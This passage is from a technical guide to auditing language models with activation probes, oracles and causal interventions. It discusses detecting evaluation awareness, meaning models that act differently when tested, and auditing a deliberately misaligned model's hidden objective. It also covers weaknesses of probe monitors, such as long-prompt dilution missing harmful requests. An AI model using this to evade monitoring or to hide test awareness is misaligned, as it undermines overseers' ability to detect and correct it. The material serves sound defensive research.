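where D₁ is the probe's own error. On randomised data there is no information left to use, and the loss is H(Y) + D₂, whichever side one randomised. Both comparisons therefore give

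I(Y; h) − D₁ + D₂.

Zhu and Rudzicz also report that the two criteria largely agreed in experiments on which probe to choose.

The equivalence between randomising the labels and randomising the activations is less convincing for the controls that researchers use. Hewitt and Liang's random tags still depend on the word, so a probe can predict them for words it has seen, and a fastText vector is not random. In the idealised case, neither method would detect a probe that assembles the concept from features A and B, because both methods break the connection between the label and those features.

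### Language models that describe activations

The most expressive tools for reading activations are language models. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes a model that receives activation vectors in place of some of its input tokens and answers questions about them in words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two models together. The verbaliser describes an activation h in a text z, and the reconstructor predicts h from z alone. Training minimises the average squared distance between h and this prediction. Anthropic used this method when auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release.

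Such a reader can recover part of the prompt from the activation and then work out the answer from it, as anyone with the prompt could. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) calls this *text inversion*. The quadratic probe has the same problem, but this reader can make far longer inferences than multiplying two coordinates.

Li and colleagues tested whether text inversion could account for LIT's scores on factual questions. They trained a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B on 8.8 million passages of web text to reconstruct prompts from activations. They then gave the reconstructed prompt and the question to an ordinary Llama, which had no access to the activations. This two-step method averaged 64%, the same as LIT. It scored higher than LIT on which country a food comes from (59% against 45%) and lower on which sport an athlete plays (76% against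 84%). Enough of the prompt could be recovered from the activations to explain most of LIT's success.

One remedy is to ask the probe only for information that the prompt does not contain. *Activation Oracles* uses evaluation tasks of this kind. Bauer and colleagues had a language model split another model's reasoning into two parts and write a question about the second. The question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from the model's activations on it. When they replaced the old question-and-answer training data with these questions, the oracle's score on their benchmark rose from 0.244 to 0.310, where 0 is chance.

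Some evidence suggests that oracles draw on more than the text. When Bauer and colleagues asked why Qwen3-8B was about to abandon a line of reasoning, an oracle given the last 50 activations averaged 2.10 out of 5, which was better than Qwen3-8B did with the full text. With only the last activation, the oracle scored 1.26. Language models graded the answers, a method Bauer and colleagues call noisy. On narrower tasks, oracles with extra training consistently failed to beat simple linear probes.

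The natural language autoencoder raises the same doubt. Its descriptions sometimes quote the prompt. They have fewer than 500 tokens, so they can't contain all of a long prompt, but a few telling details may be enough to infer the rest. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that a language model with the full input would probably score high on all their accuracy tasks, and that the verbaliser could in principle infer things that the activation does not encode.

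They used three manipulations to check whether the descriptions track evaluation awareness. The first compared tests with ordinary use. Descriptions suggested awareness in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned being tested. Descriptions suggested awareness in only two of 50 ordinary coding transcripts, both of which were conversations about designing evaluations. A reader with only the text might well have flagged those two. Some descriptions named the benchmark whose format the prompt followed.

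Rewriting the prompts to look more realistic lowered the measured awareness or left it unchanged on all 11 evaluations tested. This is also weak evidence against text inversion, because rewriting changes the text too.

Steering gave better evidence. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues added a direction for "being tested" to the activations, measured awareness rose on all six evaluations, and when they subtracted it, measured awareness fell. The prompts were the same, so the verbaliser was probably responding to the activations, although steering can also change the responses that the activations are taken from. But the direction came from prompts that told the model it was being tested, so the experiment shows that the verbaliser can read such a direction, not that the unsteered model had concluded it was in a test.

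A model that reads activations can also draw on its own training. In another experiment, the autoencoder helped auditing agents discover why a deliberately misaligned model behaved as it did, and its output sometimes named an invented Oxford study from that model's training documents. The verbaliser had started as a copy of the same model, so the name may have come from its own weights rather than from the activations. The source hardly matters to an auditor looking for a hidden objective, but it does matter for a claim about what a particular activation represents. A verbaliser that started from a model not trained on those documents would be a useful comparison.

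Many errors are harder to detect than a wrong quotation. *How robust are natural language autoencoders?* points out that if a description mentions dogs when the text is a baking recipe, the description is probably wrong about the model's computation, but nobody can rule out that it is right. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trust broad themes more than details, and they trust a claim more when it recurs at several tokens. They tested these rules only on claims about the input, which they could check.

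The form of the question also matters. Bauer and colleagues found that oracles built on Qwen tend to answer "No" whatever the question. On one task, an oracle had an accuracy of 0.50 but an AUC of 0.83 when they compared its scores for "Yes" and "No". Donnelly and colleagues put "evaluation" and "deployment" in both orders and averaged the results, in case their oracle favoured the later option. Sampling several answers helps guard against invention. An oracle guessing a secret word was right 46.6% of the time, but 94.3% of the time when at least eight of ten samples agreed, which happened in only 19.4% of cases. Agreement does not rule out text inversion, because all ten samples could rest on the same recovered text.

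An oracle's failure to mention a concept is also weak evidence that the concept is absent from the activation. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes whether an activation contains a concept from whether an oracle can put it into words, and studies fine-tuned oracles that are blind to particular concepts.

An auditor who uses such a reader should also ask the same language model each question with only the original text, and again with text reconstructed from the activation. Giving the reader an activation from an unrelated prompt shows how much of its answer comes from the question alone. The auditor can also apply the control with arbitrary combinations by asking whether exactly one of two irrelevant facts about a prompt is true. If the reader usually gets this right, it may be combining the facts itself, and it could work out an answer about test awareness in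 the same way.

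## Setting detection thresholds when many probes are run

Auditors usually run more than one probe. Suppose an auditor tests for 25 concepts at each of a model's 60 layers, using four probe families. That makes 25 × 60 × 4 = 6,000 tests. If the auditor reports every probe with p below 0.05, meaning chance alone would produce such a score less than 5% of the time, about 300 probes will pass even if the activations carry no information about any of the concepts.

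These false detections tend to cluster. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so a concept that passes the threshold by chance at layer 31 will often pass at layers 30 and 32 too, and with more than one probe family. A single chance result can therefore produce detections at ten adjacent layers, which can look like ten independent confirmations.

Auditors often run more tests than their reports show. *Mega-analysis methods in ENIGMA*, a guide to pooled brain-imaging studies, advises researchers to correct for every measurement and hypothesis in a study as well as every location in the brain. For probes, the count includes token positions, penalties and random seeds. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained each probe from 100 random seeds and kept the seed with the lowest validation loss. The best seed on the test data often did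 much better than the one they kept, so an auditor who picked seeds by test score would report inflated results.

### A dead salmon and a random network

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain activity that predicted the emotions in the pictures, because it tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the exercise on a BERT model with random weights. The study averaged the activations within each of 300 film-review sentences, then correlated every principal component in every layer with whether the review was positive. Several components reached p < 0.05, and a simple probe scored above chance in cross-validation.

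The study deliberately omitted the correction, which by its own account should remove these correlations. A correction does not help when a probe really can read the label from an untrained network, so the study's appendix compares probes on a pretrained model with probes on 100 randomly initialised copies. When predicting the sentiment of 1,000 sentences, probes on every layer of pretrained BERT did far better than chance, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random copies. For part-of-speech tags, only the middle layers were statistically distinguishable from the random copies.

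Even the part-of-speech result is significant only if each layer is tested on its own. With 100 random copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.0099. Dividing 0.05 by BERT's 12 layers gives a threshold of about 0.0042, which no layer could have reached.

### The permutation test

A permutation test measures how high a probe would score if the labels had nothing to do with the activations. For one concept, layer and probe family, the auditor

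1. fixes the training procedure, the cross-validation folds and the score, such as AUC;
2. trains the probe on the real labels and records its score;
3. shuffles the labels, trains the probe again from scratch and records the new score;
4. repeats the third step B times;
5. calculates

p = (1 + number of shuffled scores at least as high as the real one) / (B + 1).

If 4 of 999 scores from shuffled labels are at least as high as the real score, p is (4 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.005. The formula adds 1 to both counts because the real labelling is also one of the possible orders. If the labels are unrelated to the activations, the real score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 1,000 scores.

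Without the added 1, a probe that beat every shuffle would have a p-value of zero and pass any correction for multiple tests, however many the auditor ran. *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) calls this the most worrying result of a common software error. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves that the formula is exact under certain conditions, including that no shuffle is equivalent to another or to the original order.

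In cross-validation, every example helps to train the probes that score the others, so the auditor has to retrain after each shuffle of the labels. Braun compared retraining with resampling the examples while keeping the fitted probe, using simulations with no real effect. At a nominal false positive rate of 5%, resampling gave false positives in 3.0% to 8.7% of runs, and retraining in 2.0% to 2.5%. If a separate test set played no part in training or choosing the probe, the auditor only needs to shuffle the test labels and rescore the same predictions.

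### Shuffling whole groups

The shuffled labels need the same group structure as the real ones. Suppose a probe is 58% accurate on the 400 test transcripts in the earlier example, which come from 40 templates. Shuffling the labels across individual transcripts gives a p-value of about 0.0007. Shuffling them across whole templates gives about 0.16 if the probe treats all paraphrases of a template alike.

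When the label varies within a template, the auditor instead shuffles labels within each template, as in the control task for such labels. *Permutation inference for the general linear model*, a brain-imaging reference, describes both schemes and how they limit the number of possible shuffles. *Multi-level block permutation* extends them to nested groups and reports that the extended schemes control false positives even under strong dependence but unavoidably lose some power.

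A small number of groups can make a low p-value impossible. The six topics in the earlier example give only 20 labellings to compare. The real labelling and its reverse always score the same, so p cannot fall below 2/20, or 0.10. More computation cannot lower this limit, so an auditor who needs a smaller p-value has to collect more topics.

### What to randomise

Shuffling the labels tests only whether the activations predict the label at all. A probe can pass this test on an untrained network if the prompts' wording reveals the label. To test whether training made the property easier to read from the activations, the auditor randomises the model's weights instead of the labels. What this second test measures depends on which weights the auditor randomises.

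*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* illustrates this with a probe that predicts the latitude and longitude of places from their names in Pythia-160M, a small open model. The study kept the trained word embeddings and randomised the layers above them. The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45, far above guessing, and the random layers lowered this to about 0.38 by the end of the network. The trained layers did slightly better than the embeddings, and the last trained layer scored about 25 standard deviations above the random ones. Keeping the embeddings separates what the layers add from what the embeddings already contain, whereas randomising them too would have attributed both contributions to the layers.

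The study also suggests random rotations of the activations as a comparison that takes little compute. Rotations cannot test an ordinary linear probe, because rotating the activations h and the weights w together leaves w · h and the length of w unchanged. A linear probe with a penalty on the length of w therefore gets the same score before and after. Rotations are useful only for testing claims about individual coordinates, such as the claim that a single neuron encodes a concept.

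### Correcting for the whole sweep

The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests. This keeps the chance of even one false detection at or below 5%, whether or not the tests are independent. For 6,000 tests, the threshold is 0.0000083. The smallest p-value that B shuffles can give is 1/(B + 1), so the auditor needs

B + 1 ≥ 6,000 / 0.05 = 120,000,

which means at least 119,999 shuffles for each test. By the same count as for the six topics, the data must also contain at least 22 groups, half of them positive, because 20 groups allow only 92,378 distinct shuffles.

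The table compares this with methods that need less computation. Its figures are based on a tenth of a second per cross-validated training run, with the auditor doing the runs one after another.

| Method | What it keeps at or below 5% | Shuffles | Training runs | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni on all 6,000 tests | Chance of any false detection | 119,999 | 720 million | 2.3 years |
| Maximum over the sweep | Chance of any false detection | 999 | 6 million | 7 days |
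| False-discovery-rate control, if 60 tests pass | Expected share of detections that are false | 1,999 | 12 million | 14 days |
| Choose on validation data, then test once per concept | Chance of any false detection among 25 concepts | 499 | 6,000 | 10 minutes |

Braun's method removes most of the retraining for some probe families. It uses ridge regression, which fits labels coded as 1 and −1 by least squares with a penalty on large weights. If y is the list of labels, the held-out predictions are

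ŷ = Πy,

where the matrix Π depends on the activations, the folds and the penalty but not on the labels. The auditor computes Π once, and each shuffle then takes a single multiplication. For two sets of 1,000 questions, 24 layers and 1,000 shuffles, Braun estimates that this stage takes seconds on a laptop. Quadratic and kernel probes can use the same shortcut if ridge regression fits them and their features are fixed beforehand. Probes with a hidden layer cannot.

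To set the threshold, the auditor shuffles the labels once, runs the entire sweep on them and keeps only the highest score. Doing this 999 times gives 999 maxima, and a probe trained on the real labels counts as a detection if its score beats at least 95% of them. *Connectivity-based fixel enhancement* describes the equivalent for brain scans, where researchers permute whole images to preserve the dependence between locations. Using the same shuffled labels for the whole sweep likewise preserves the dependence between layers. If 60 layers behave like ten independent ones, their maximum is lower than that of 60 independent layers, so the threshold is lower too. A Bonferroni correction doesn't account for this dependence and therefore loses power.

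When all 25 concepts label the same prompts, each shuffle should move a prompt's 25 labels together. The auditor should also put the scores on a common scale before taking the maximum, because rare concepts have noisier scores. For a probe without any skill, the standard deviation of the AUC on n₁ positive and n₀ negative examples is

√( (n₁ + n₀ + 1) / (12 n₁n₀) ).

When labels are shuffled, the standard deviation of a probe's AUC is about 0.026 for 250 examples of each kind but 0.066 for 20 positives and 500 negatives. If the auditor used the raw AUC, the rarest concepts would therefore set the threshold for all the others. The auditor can avoid this by subtracting the mean of each probe's shuffled AUCs and dividing by their standard deviation.

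The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate. It ranks the m p-values from lowest to highest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most 0.05k/m, and reports the first k as detections. When many concepts are present, it finds more of them than Bonferroni but also reports some false detections.

A procedure that limits the share of false detections across all probes can mislead an auditor, because it counts tests while readers care about concepts. Suppose the model encodes five of the 25 concepts and all 240 probes for each one detect it, giving 1,200 true detections. If 5% of all detections can be false, the procedure allows about 63 false ones. That is about three for each of the 20 absent concepts, so the audit could report all 25 as present. To avoid this, the auditor can use the maximum over a concept's 240 probes to get one p-value per concept, then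 apply the procedure to those 25 p-values.

The approach is better suited to searches over thousands of candidates. A sparse autoencoder, for example, breaks activations into many features that researchers hope to interpret. With 32,000 features, about 1,600 would pass at p < 0.05 by chance. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) controls the false discovery rate with *knockoffs*, artificial copies of the features that have the same correlations with one another but no link of their own to the label. A feature counts as a discovery only if it predicts the label clearly better than its copy does.

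The auditor can use training and validation data to pick one layer and probe family for each concept, then score only that probe on untouched test data. This leaves 25 tests, one per concept, so the Bonferroni threshold is 0.002 and 499 shuffles of the test labels are enough. The method requires setting aside some data, and an unlucky choice of layer can miss a real concept, but it avoids the upward bias of reporting the maximum score over the sweep. If 240 independent probes had no skill and their AUCs had a standard deviation of 0.03, the highest AUC would still average about 0.58.

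Kong and Li (2026) followed this approach in *Same Evidence, Different Target*, a study of whether activations show how a piece of evidence bears on a causal claim. The evidence can support the claim, count against it, leave it unresolved or concern a different question. They fixed the layer, the token and the penalty before testing, and trained a linear probe on 144 prompts from 18 scenarios. The test set had 98 prompts from 49 other study settings. For each of 1,000 shuffles, they drew a random relabelling for each training scenario, applied it to all of that scenario's prompts, retrained the probe and scored it on the unchanged test set.

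On each of three models, the probes trained on real labels reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each label) of 0.654 to 0.659 and outscored those trained on shuffled labels. In one further analysis, the penalty was chosen by cross-validation, and that choice was repeated within every shuffle. If an auditor tunes the penalty only on the real labels, the comparison can unfairly favor them.

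The chosen layer is often unstable. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* picked layers for its harmful-request probes using only the training prompts in each of eight folds. On Llama 3.1 8B, the chosen layer ranged from 12 to 23. Fixing one layer for all folds gave much the same results, so an auditor can conclude little from which layer is selected.

### How many detections are real

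The chance that a detection is false depends partly on how many of the candidate concepts the model encodes, so it can be much higher than 1% even when the p-value is 0.01. Suppose an auditor screens 1,000 concepts, of which the model encodes 10. On average, a test with 90% power and a 1% false-positive rate detects nine of those 10 and also flags about 9.9 of the 990 that are absent, so only nine of about 19 detections are real.

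In general, if π is the share of candidates that the model encodes, W the power and α the false-positive rate, the share of detections that are real is

πW / ( πW + (1 − π)α ).

Lowering α to 0.1% in the example leaves about one false detection beside the nine real ones, so about 90% of detections are real. Choosing better candidate concepts helps even more. If the auditor tests 25 concepts chosen for good reasons and the model encodes 10 of them, the original 1% threshold produces, on average, nine real detections and 0.15 false ones.

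An auditor never knows π, and α is usually higher than the nominal rate because shuffling the labels only controls for chance. A probe that relies on the opening word of a prompt, for example, passes every permutation test. To estimate the real rate, the auditor can run the whole procedure on concepts that the model is unlikely to encode, such as the arbitrary combinations from the previous section, and calculate the fraction that pass.

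### Known positives and null results

If no probe passes, either the concept is absent or the test was too weak to find it. The auditor can tell these apart only by running the same procedure on concepts known to be present. A model organism provides some of these known positives, and adding a chosen direction to the activations for half the prompts creates others at any strength. The share that the procedure detects estimates its power. Twenty known positives give only a rough estimate, since detecting 18 of them would be consistent with a true power anywhere from about 70% to 97%.

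The known positives have to be about as hard to find as the target. Showing that the procedure detects the language of a prompt tells an auditor little about its power to detect test awareness. Tests on the known positives should also use the same number of labelled examples, the same share of positive examples and the same threshold as the test for the target. The threshold has to match because correcting for 6,000 tests reduces power as well as false detections.

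Braun proposes reporting a *detection floor* for contamination, the smallest number of times benchmark questions must appear in the training data for the test to detect them with 80% power. In simulations, his test reached that power when a probe's accuracy rose by only one to two points between the embedding layer and its best layer. But the test missed contamination in real models known to be contaminated, so its negative results on other models are no evidence that those models are clean.

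Comparisons between two probes need power too. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) estimates it by repeatedly drawing part of the test data and counting how often the difference is significant, with 80% as the usual target. The underlying test, McNemar's, uses only the examples on which the probes disagree. If b is the number that only the first probe gets right and c the number that only the second does, the statistic is

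(b − c)² / (b + c),

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. A nonlinear probe that wins 30 disagreements and loses 15 scores 5.0. With a third as many test examples and the same proportions, it would score 1.7, and the auditor would find no significant difference.

### False detections and false alarms

Permutation tests limit false detections, which are mistakes about a model, but not false alarms, which are mistakes about a single prompt. With 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative examples, an AUC of 0.60 is more than seven standard deviations above chance, so the activations almost certainly carry information about the label. A probe with that AUC, used to screen requests, would still either miss most harmful ones or stop many harmless ones.

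*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* shows how much a probe's alarm rate depends on the prompts. The study trained linear probes for harmful requests on four base models with XSTest, a set of 450 prompts in which the safe ones use the same alarming words as the unsafe ones. It then applied the probes to ordinary instructions and to OR-Bench, a benchmark of harmful requests and harmless ones that sound harmful. At the default threshold, an estimated probability of 0.5, the probes flagged 59% to 81% of the harmful requests, 29% to 42% of the harmless requests that sound harmful, and at most 3% of the ordinary instructions. When the same probes were applied to models distilled from the base ones, they flagged 38% to 68% of the harmless requests that sound harmful.

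A threshold chosen on XSTest to catch 90% of its unsafe prompts caught only 19% to 34% of the harmful prompts in OR-Bench, because these received lower scores. AUC did not reveal the problem, since it compares scores only within a dataset. If every score in a new dataset dropped by the same amount, the AUC would stay the same, but harmful prompts could fall below the threshold.

Kramár and colleagues met a similar problem with prompt length when they built probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They chose thresholds on short prompts, weighting false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks. The long prompts in their tests averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The table gives error rates in per cent for three of their probes.

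| Probe | False alarms, ordinary short prompts | False alarms, benign security questions | False alarms, ordinary long prompts | Missed attacks, long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, averaged over tokens | 1.05 | 11.41 | 0.5 | 99.13 |
| Highest-scoring token for each of 20 heads | 1.12 | 6.04 | 82.14 | 0.0 |
| Highest average over ten-token windows | 0.7 | 6.71 | 1.23 | 3.03 |

Averaging probe scores over a very long prompt dilutes the signal from a short harmful request until it is undetectable. Taking the highest-scoring token probably fails for the same reason as a sweep of 6,000 probes, because each additional token or probe is another chance for a false alarm. If each token independently had a one-in-a-million chance of falsely crossing the threshold, a 1,000-token prompt would raise a false alarm 0.1% of the time and a 900,000-token prompt 59% of the time.

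When harmful requests are rare, most of a probe's alarms can be false even if its false-alarm rate is low. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, a probe that catches 70% of harmful requests and flags 1% of the rest raises more than 140 false alarms for each correct one. Anyone who deploys a probe should set its threshold on recent benign traffic of the kind it will screen, with separate samples for long prompts and for harmless requests on sensitive subjects. The samples need to be large, because being 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 independent benign prompts with no alarms.

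## Testing whether the model uses what the probe finds

A probe can pass every test for a real detection and still read something the model does not use. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a thought experiment. A language model that chooses correctly between "is" and "are" gets one extra neuron in a middle layer. The neuron outputs −1 when the subject of the sentence is masculine and +1 when it is feminine, but has no connections to later layers. A linear probe on that layer would detect gender perfectly, yet the model would produce the same text as before.

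Real models have no planted neurons, but they often have directions that separate inputs by a property the task does not need (Ravichander and colleagues, 2021, cited by Sutter, Yao and colleagues). An auditor who wants to claim that a model behaves well *because* it recognises tests therefore has to change the activations and see whether the behaviour changes.

### Removing a property and changing its value

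For a linear probe, let ŵ be the weights scaled to length one. To remove the property, the auditor subtracts the part of the activation that lies along ŵ while the model runs:

h′ = h − (ŵ · h)ŵ.

To change the property's value, the auditor moves the projection to a chosen number c:

h′ = h + (c − ŵ · h)ŵ.

Removing the property tests whether the behaviour depends on it, and changing its value tests whether that alone is enough to alter the behaviour. In Donnelly and colleagues' section-sign model, removing test awareness should make the sign disappear from answers to benchmark prompts, and setting c to its typical benchmark value should make the sign appear in ordinary conversations. Both results should be compared with those of edits along random directions, because any large edit can disrupt a model.

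A model can store the same property along many directions, so removing one may leave the others intact. *Amnesic probing*, which Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2021, deals with this by removing directions repeatedly. As Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, describes the method, the researcher

1. fits a linear probe and projects its direction out of the activations;
2. fits a new probe to what remains and projects out its direction too;
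3. continues until no linear probe beats chance;
4. deletes all the collected directions while the model runs, and measures the change in its behaviour.

### Why removing one direction does not test necessity

Many studies stop after removing the first direction. They take a large drop in the model's accuracy as evidence that it needs the property, and no drop as evidence that it doesn't. Jiang argues that neither conclusion follows. In Jiang's example, a network writes a yes-or-no value y twice, so that h = (y, y), and the probe reads the first copy. Removing that copy gives (0, y). The original probe now fails, but a new one can read y from the second copy. The model's accuracy collapses if later layers read the first copy and doesn't change if they read the second, even though y is still available in both cases.

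Jiang tested this on small sequence models trained to track the parity of a string of bits, the depth of nested brackets or the result of a series of permutations. After removing the probe's direction, he fitted a new probe to the altered activations. In 58 of 60 runs, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original probe's. On bracket depth, removing the direction reduced the Transformer's task accuracy by almost a third, although the new probe decoded the depth as well as the original had.

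Removing many directions reversed the finding on the other two tasks, parity and permutations. Removing one direction had reduced the models' accuracy on them by at most 4.9%, which suggested that the models hardly used what the probe found. When Jiang removed directions until probes fell to chance or 100 directions were gone, accuracy fell by 78% to 98% in nine of the ten combinations of task and model. The table gives the loss as a share of the model's accuracy above chance, next to the loss from removing the same number of random directions.

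| Task and model | Directions removed | Loss, probe directions | Loss, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, small Transformer | 96 on average | 0.945 | 0.001 |
| Permutations, small Transformer | 96 on average | 0.968 | 0.039 |
| Bracket depth, small Transformer | 32 | 0.829 | 0.038 |
| Bracket depth, small Transformer | 100 | 0.932 | 0.586 |
| Parity, fine-tuned Pythia-160M | up to 256 | 0.71 | 0.024 |
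| Parity, fine-tuned Mamba-130M | up to 256 | 0.89 | 0.013 |

The two rows for bracket depth show why the random comparison matters. The small models have only 128 coordinates, so deleting 100 at random cuts performance by more than half. When only 32 directions are deleted, the damage is specific to the probe's directions.

The results for the two pretrained models are less certain. Only 4 of the 16 erasures at that scale brought probes down to chance, so a complete erasure might harm performance more than the table shows. The Pythia figure also varied widely between fine-tuning runs, with a standard deviation of 0.35.

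Refitting the probe takes little compute, and an auditor should do it before interpreting any removal experiment. The probe and the intervention must also act on the same vector. Jiang found that one common software setting returns the last layer's activations after a final normalisation, while the intervention changes them before it. With that setting, the probe is fitted to a different vector from the one the auditor edits.

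### When there is no single direction to remove

In one of Jiang's parity runs, removing 23 directions reduced a newly trained linear probe to chance, but the model still solved the task. Linear removal can't show whether the model stored the parity nonlinearly at that layer or later layers computed it from other information.

The linear procedure fails on XOR. If the four points are equally common, training a linear probe by logistic regression brings its weights to zero, and the probe does no better than chance. The loop would therefore stop before removing anything, and the property would wrongly be counted as removed. Nonlinear versions exist, but Jiang cites work by Ravfogel and colleagues (2022) in which blocking one kind of nonlinear probe did not stop another kind from reading the property.

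Removing a direction sometimes sets a property instead of erasing it. In the BlueDot puzzle, a projection near zero on the food axis meant that the text mentioned a country. Projecting out that axis gives every text a projection of zero, so later layers would process every text as if it mentioned a country. The edit also erases "food", so an auditor who saw the network's answers change could not tell which of the two effects had caused it.

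Changing the value is also harder. With a nonlinear probe, the direction that raises the score s differs from one activation to the next, so the usual method is to take small steps along the gradient:

h′ = h + η∇s(h),

where η is the step size. This finds an activation that changes the *probe's* answer, which may mean nothing to the model. The two-unit XOR probe from the first section shows how this happens. Near the point (1, 1), its score is 1.5 − x₁ − x₂, so the gradient lowers both coordinates equally.

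| Activation | Probe's score | Probe's answer | Coordinates, rounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | −0.5 | negative | 1, 1 |
| (0.7, 0.7) | 0.1 | positive | 1, 1 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | positive | undecided |

At (0.7, 0.7) the probe's prediction has changed, but a network that rounds each coordinate still gets 1 for both. At (0.5, 0.5) the probe's score is as high as at the real positive points, although no input produces that activation. If the model then behaved oddly, the auditor would not know whether the model uses XOR or the edit had just broken something.

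Straight-line edits can also move activations outside their normal range. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, studied questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average activations for the seven answers lie in order around a loop. When the researchers moved an activation in a straight line from one day to another, the path cut through the inside of the loop, and the model's probabilities jumped between days that are not neighbours. Some intermediate points made unrelated words more likely than any day. When they followed a curve fitted through the averages, the probabilities passed through the days in order. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) also reports that linear steering pushed a model's predictions away from the target distribution, while following the curve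 kept them closer.

### Alignment maps and interchange interventions

A researcher can edit an activation using values copied from another real prompt, which avoids having to invent them. The researcher first proposes an algorithm that the model might follow and looks for where the model stores one of the algorithm's variables. An *alignment map* φ is an invertible function that rewrites an activation in new coordinates, some of which the researcher assigns to that variable. To test the assignment, the researcher runs the model on a base prompt and a source prompt to get activations h_base and h_source, replaces the assigned coordinates of φ(h_base) with those of φ(h_source), and converts the result back into an activation with φ⁻¹. The model then continues its run on the base prompt from the edited activation.

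Suppose the base prompt is "Ann and Ben are at a bar, and Ben gives a mango to", which the model should complete with "Ann". The proposed algorithm's one variable records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. If the researcher copies this variable from a prompt where the first person is the giver, the algorithm's answer changes to "Ben". *Interchange-intervention accuracy* is the share of held-out pairs of prompts for which the model's answer after the swap matches the algorithm's.

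If φ only rotates the activation, the test can find a variable only if it lies along a set of ordinary directions. A nonlinear φ can also find curved encodings, but it makes the capacity problem worse than it is with probes. Researchers train a probe to predict labels, but they train φ to make the model give the algorithm's answers and then score it on that same outcome.

### The nonlinear representation dilemma

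Sutter and colleagues, in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this test is empty if φ can be any invertible function. For any network and any algorithm that solves the same task, some map has perfect interchange-intervention accuracy, provided that

- the possible inputs are countable, as texts are;
- different inputs produce different activations at every layer;
- at every layer, each possible output has at least one activation that would produce it;
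- the steps of the algorithm fit into the network's layers in the right order;
- the network solves the task.

Roughly, the proof works because each activation identifies its input, so an unlimited map can work out the algorithm's answer after any swap. Since every answer has an activation that produces it, the inverse map can send the swapped coordinates to that activation. The third assumption can fail if a model's output layer is too narrow for some words ever to be the top prediction, but Sutter and colleagues consider this rare in practice.

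The theorem proves that such a map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from limited data. The experiments are more worrying for an auditor, because ordinary training found such maps even where the last assumption fails. Nonlinear maps scored perfectly on randomly initialised Pythia models of every size tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters, though such models can't identify who receives the mango. The maps also largely succeeded on the trained 31- and 70-million-parameter models, which never learn the task.

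The largest model began to solve the task after about 3,000 training steps, and simpler maps became sufficient as it learned. Linear maps followed the model's own performance most closely, and Sutter and colleagues admit this inclines them towards the linear explanation, though they can't justify that intuition formally. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so they may have learned part of the task too.

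A powerful map can also hide where a variable is stored. In a small network that compares two pairs of objects, linear maps did much worse at the third layer than at earlier ones, which suggests that the variables are harder to manipulate there. Nonlinear maps had close to perfect accuracy at every layer.

The maps did fail one check, with low accuracy on test prompts containing names that had not appeared in training. An ordinary held-out set that reused the training names had not revealed this failure, just as new paraphrases of old templates don't reveal that a probe has memorised the templates.

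Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept the theorem but draw a milder conclusion from it. Even a contrived map gives real control over the network, so they are willing to say that the network implements the algorithm in a minimal sense. But they doubt that such a map explains anything unless it also predicts behaviour on new inputs. For example, if a child uses a general comparison to tell whether two shapes match in the same way as two faces, she should also be able to do it with arrows. An audit needs this stronger standard, because a map that controls a model on 20 test scenarios is of little use if it doesn't predict the model's behaviour in new ones.

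### Linear maps can also mislead

Restricting φ to linear functions blocks the theorem but not every false result. Go back to the model with the extra gender neuron. Let g be the neuron's value and n the activation's position along a direction that controls whether the verb is singular or plural. A linear map can define the coordinate

z = (g + n)/√2.

Suppose the base sentence has a masculine subject, the source has a feminine one, and n is the same in both. Copying z from source to base raises it by 2/√2. Converting back to g and n splits this change equally, so each rises by 1. If that is enough to move n from singular to plural, the verb changes. The researcher would conclude that gender controls the verb, even though gender has no effect on the verb in this model.

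Sutter, Yao and colleagues call this a *parasite feature*, because the map joins a direction that separates the inputs to an unrelated direction that steers the output. They trained maps to make Pythia-1B's verbs depend on the subject's gender, and succeeded with a rotation followed by a linear map on just two coordinates. Rotations alone had a weaker effect, but the researchers prove they can also produce parasite features under stricter conditions.

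The result was similar for a more plausible variable, the carry in addition. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one from the units to the tens, and a published benchmark proposed that Llama 3.1 8B may do so too. Sutter, Yao and colleagues found two coordinates through which they could apparently switch the carry on and off. But deleting both lowered the model's accuracy on two-digit sums from 99.1% to 98.8%, while deleting two random dimensions left it at about 99.1%. The model therefore hardly needed these coordinates, though the researchers warn that other parts of a network can compensate for a deletion.

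They also plotted the model's output at every point of the two-dimensional space. Real prompts with and without a carry differed along one diagonal, but the output changed along the other, and all the real prompts lay in a region where the output stayed the same. For ordinary subject-verb agreement, which the model does compute, singular prompts lay in the region that produced singular verbs, and plural prompts in the region that produced plural verbs. An auditor can make the same plot for any map with two coordinates.

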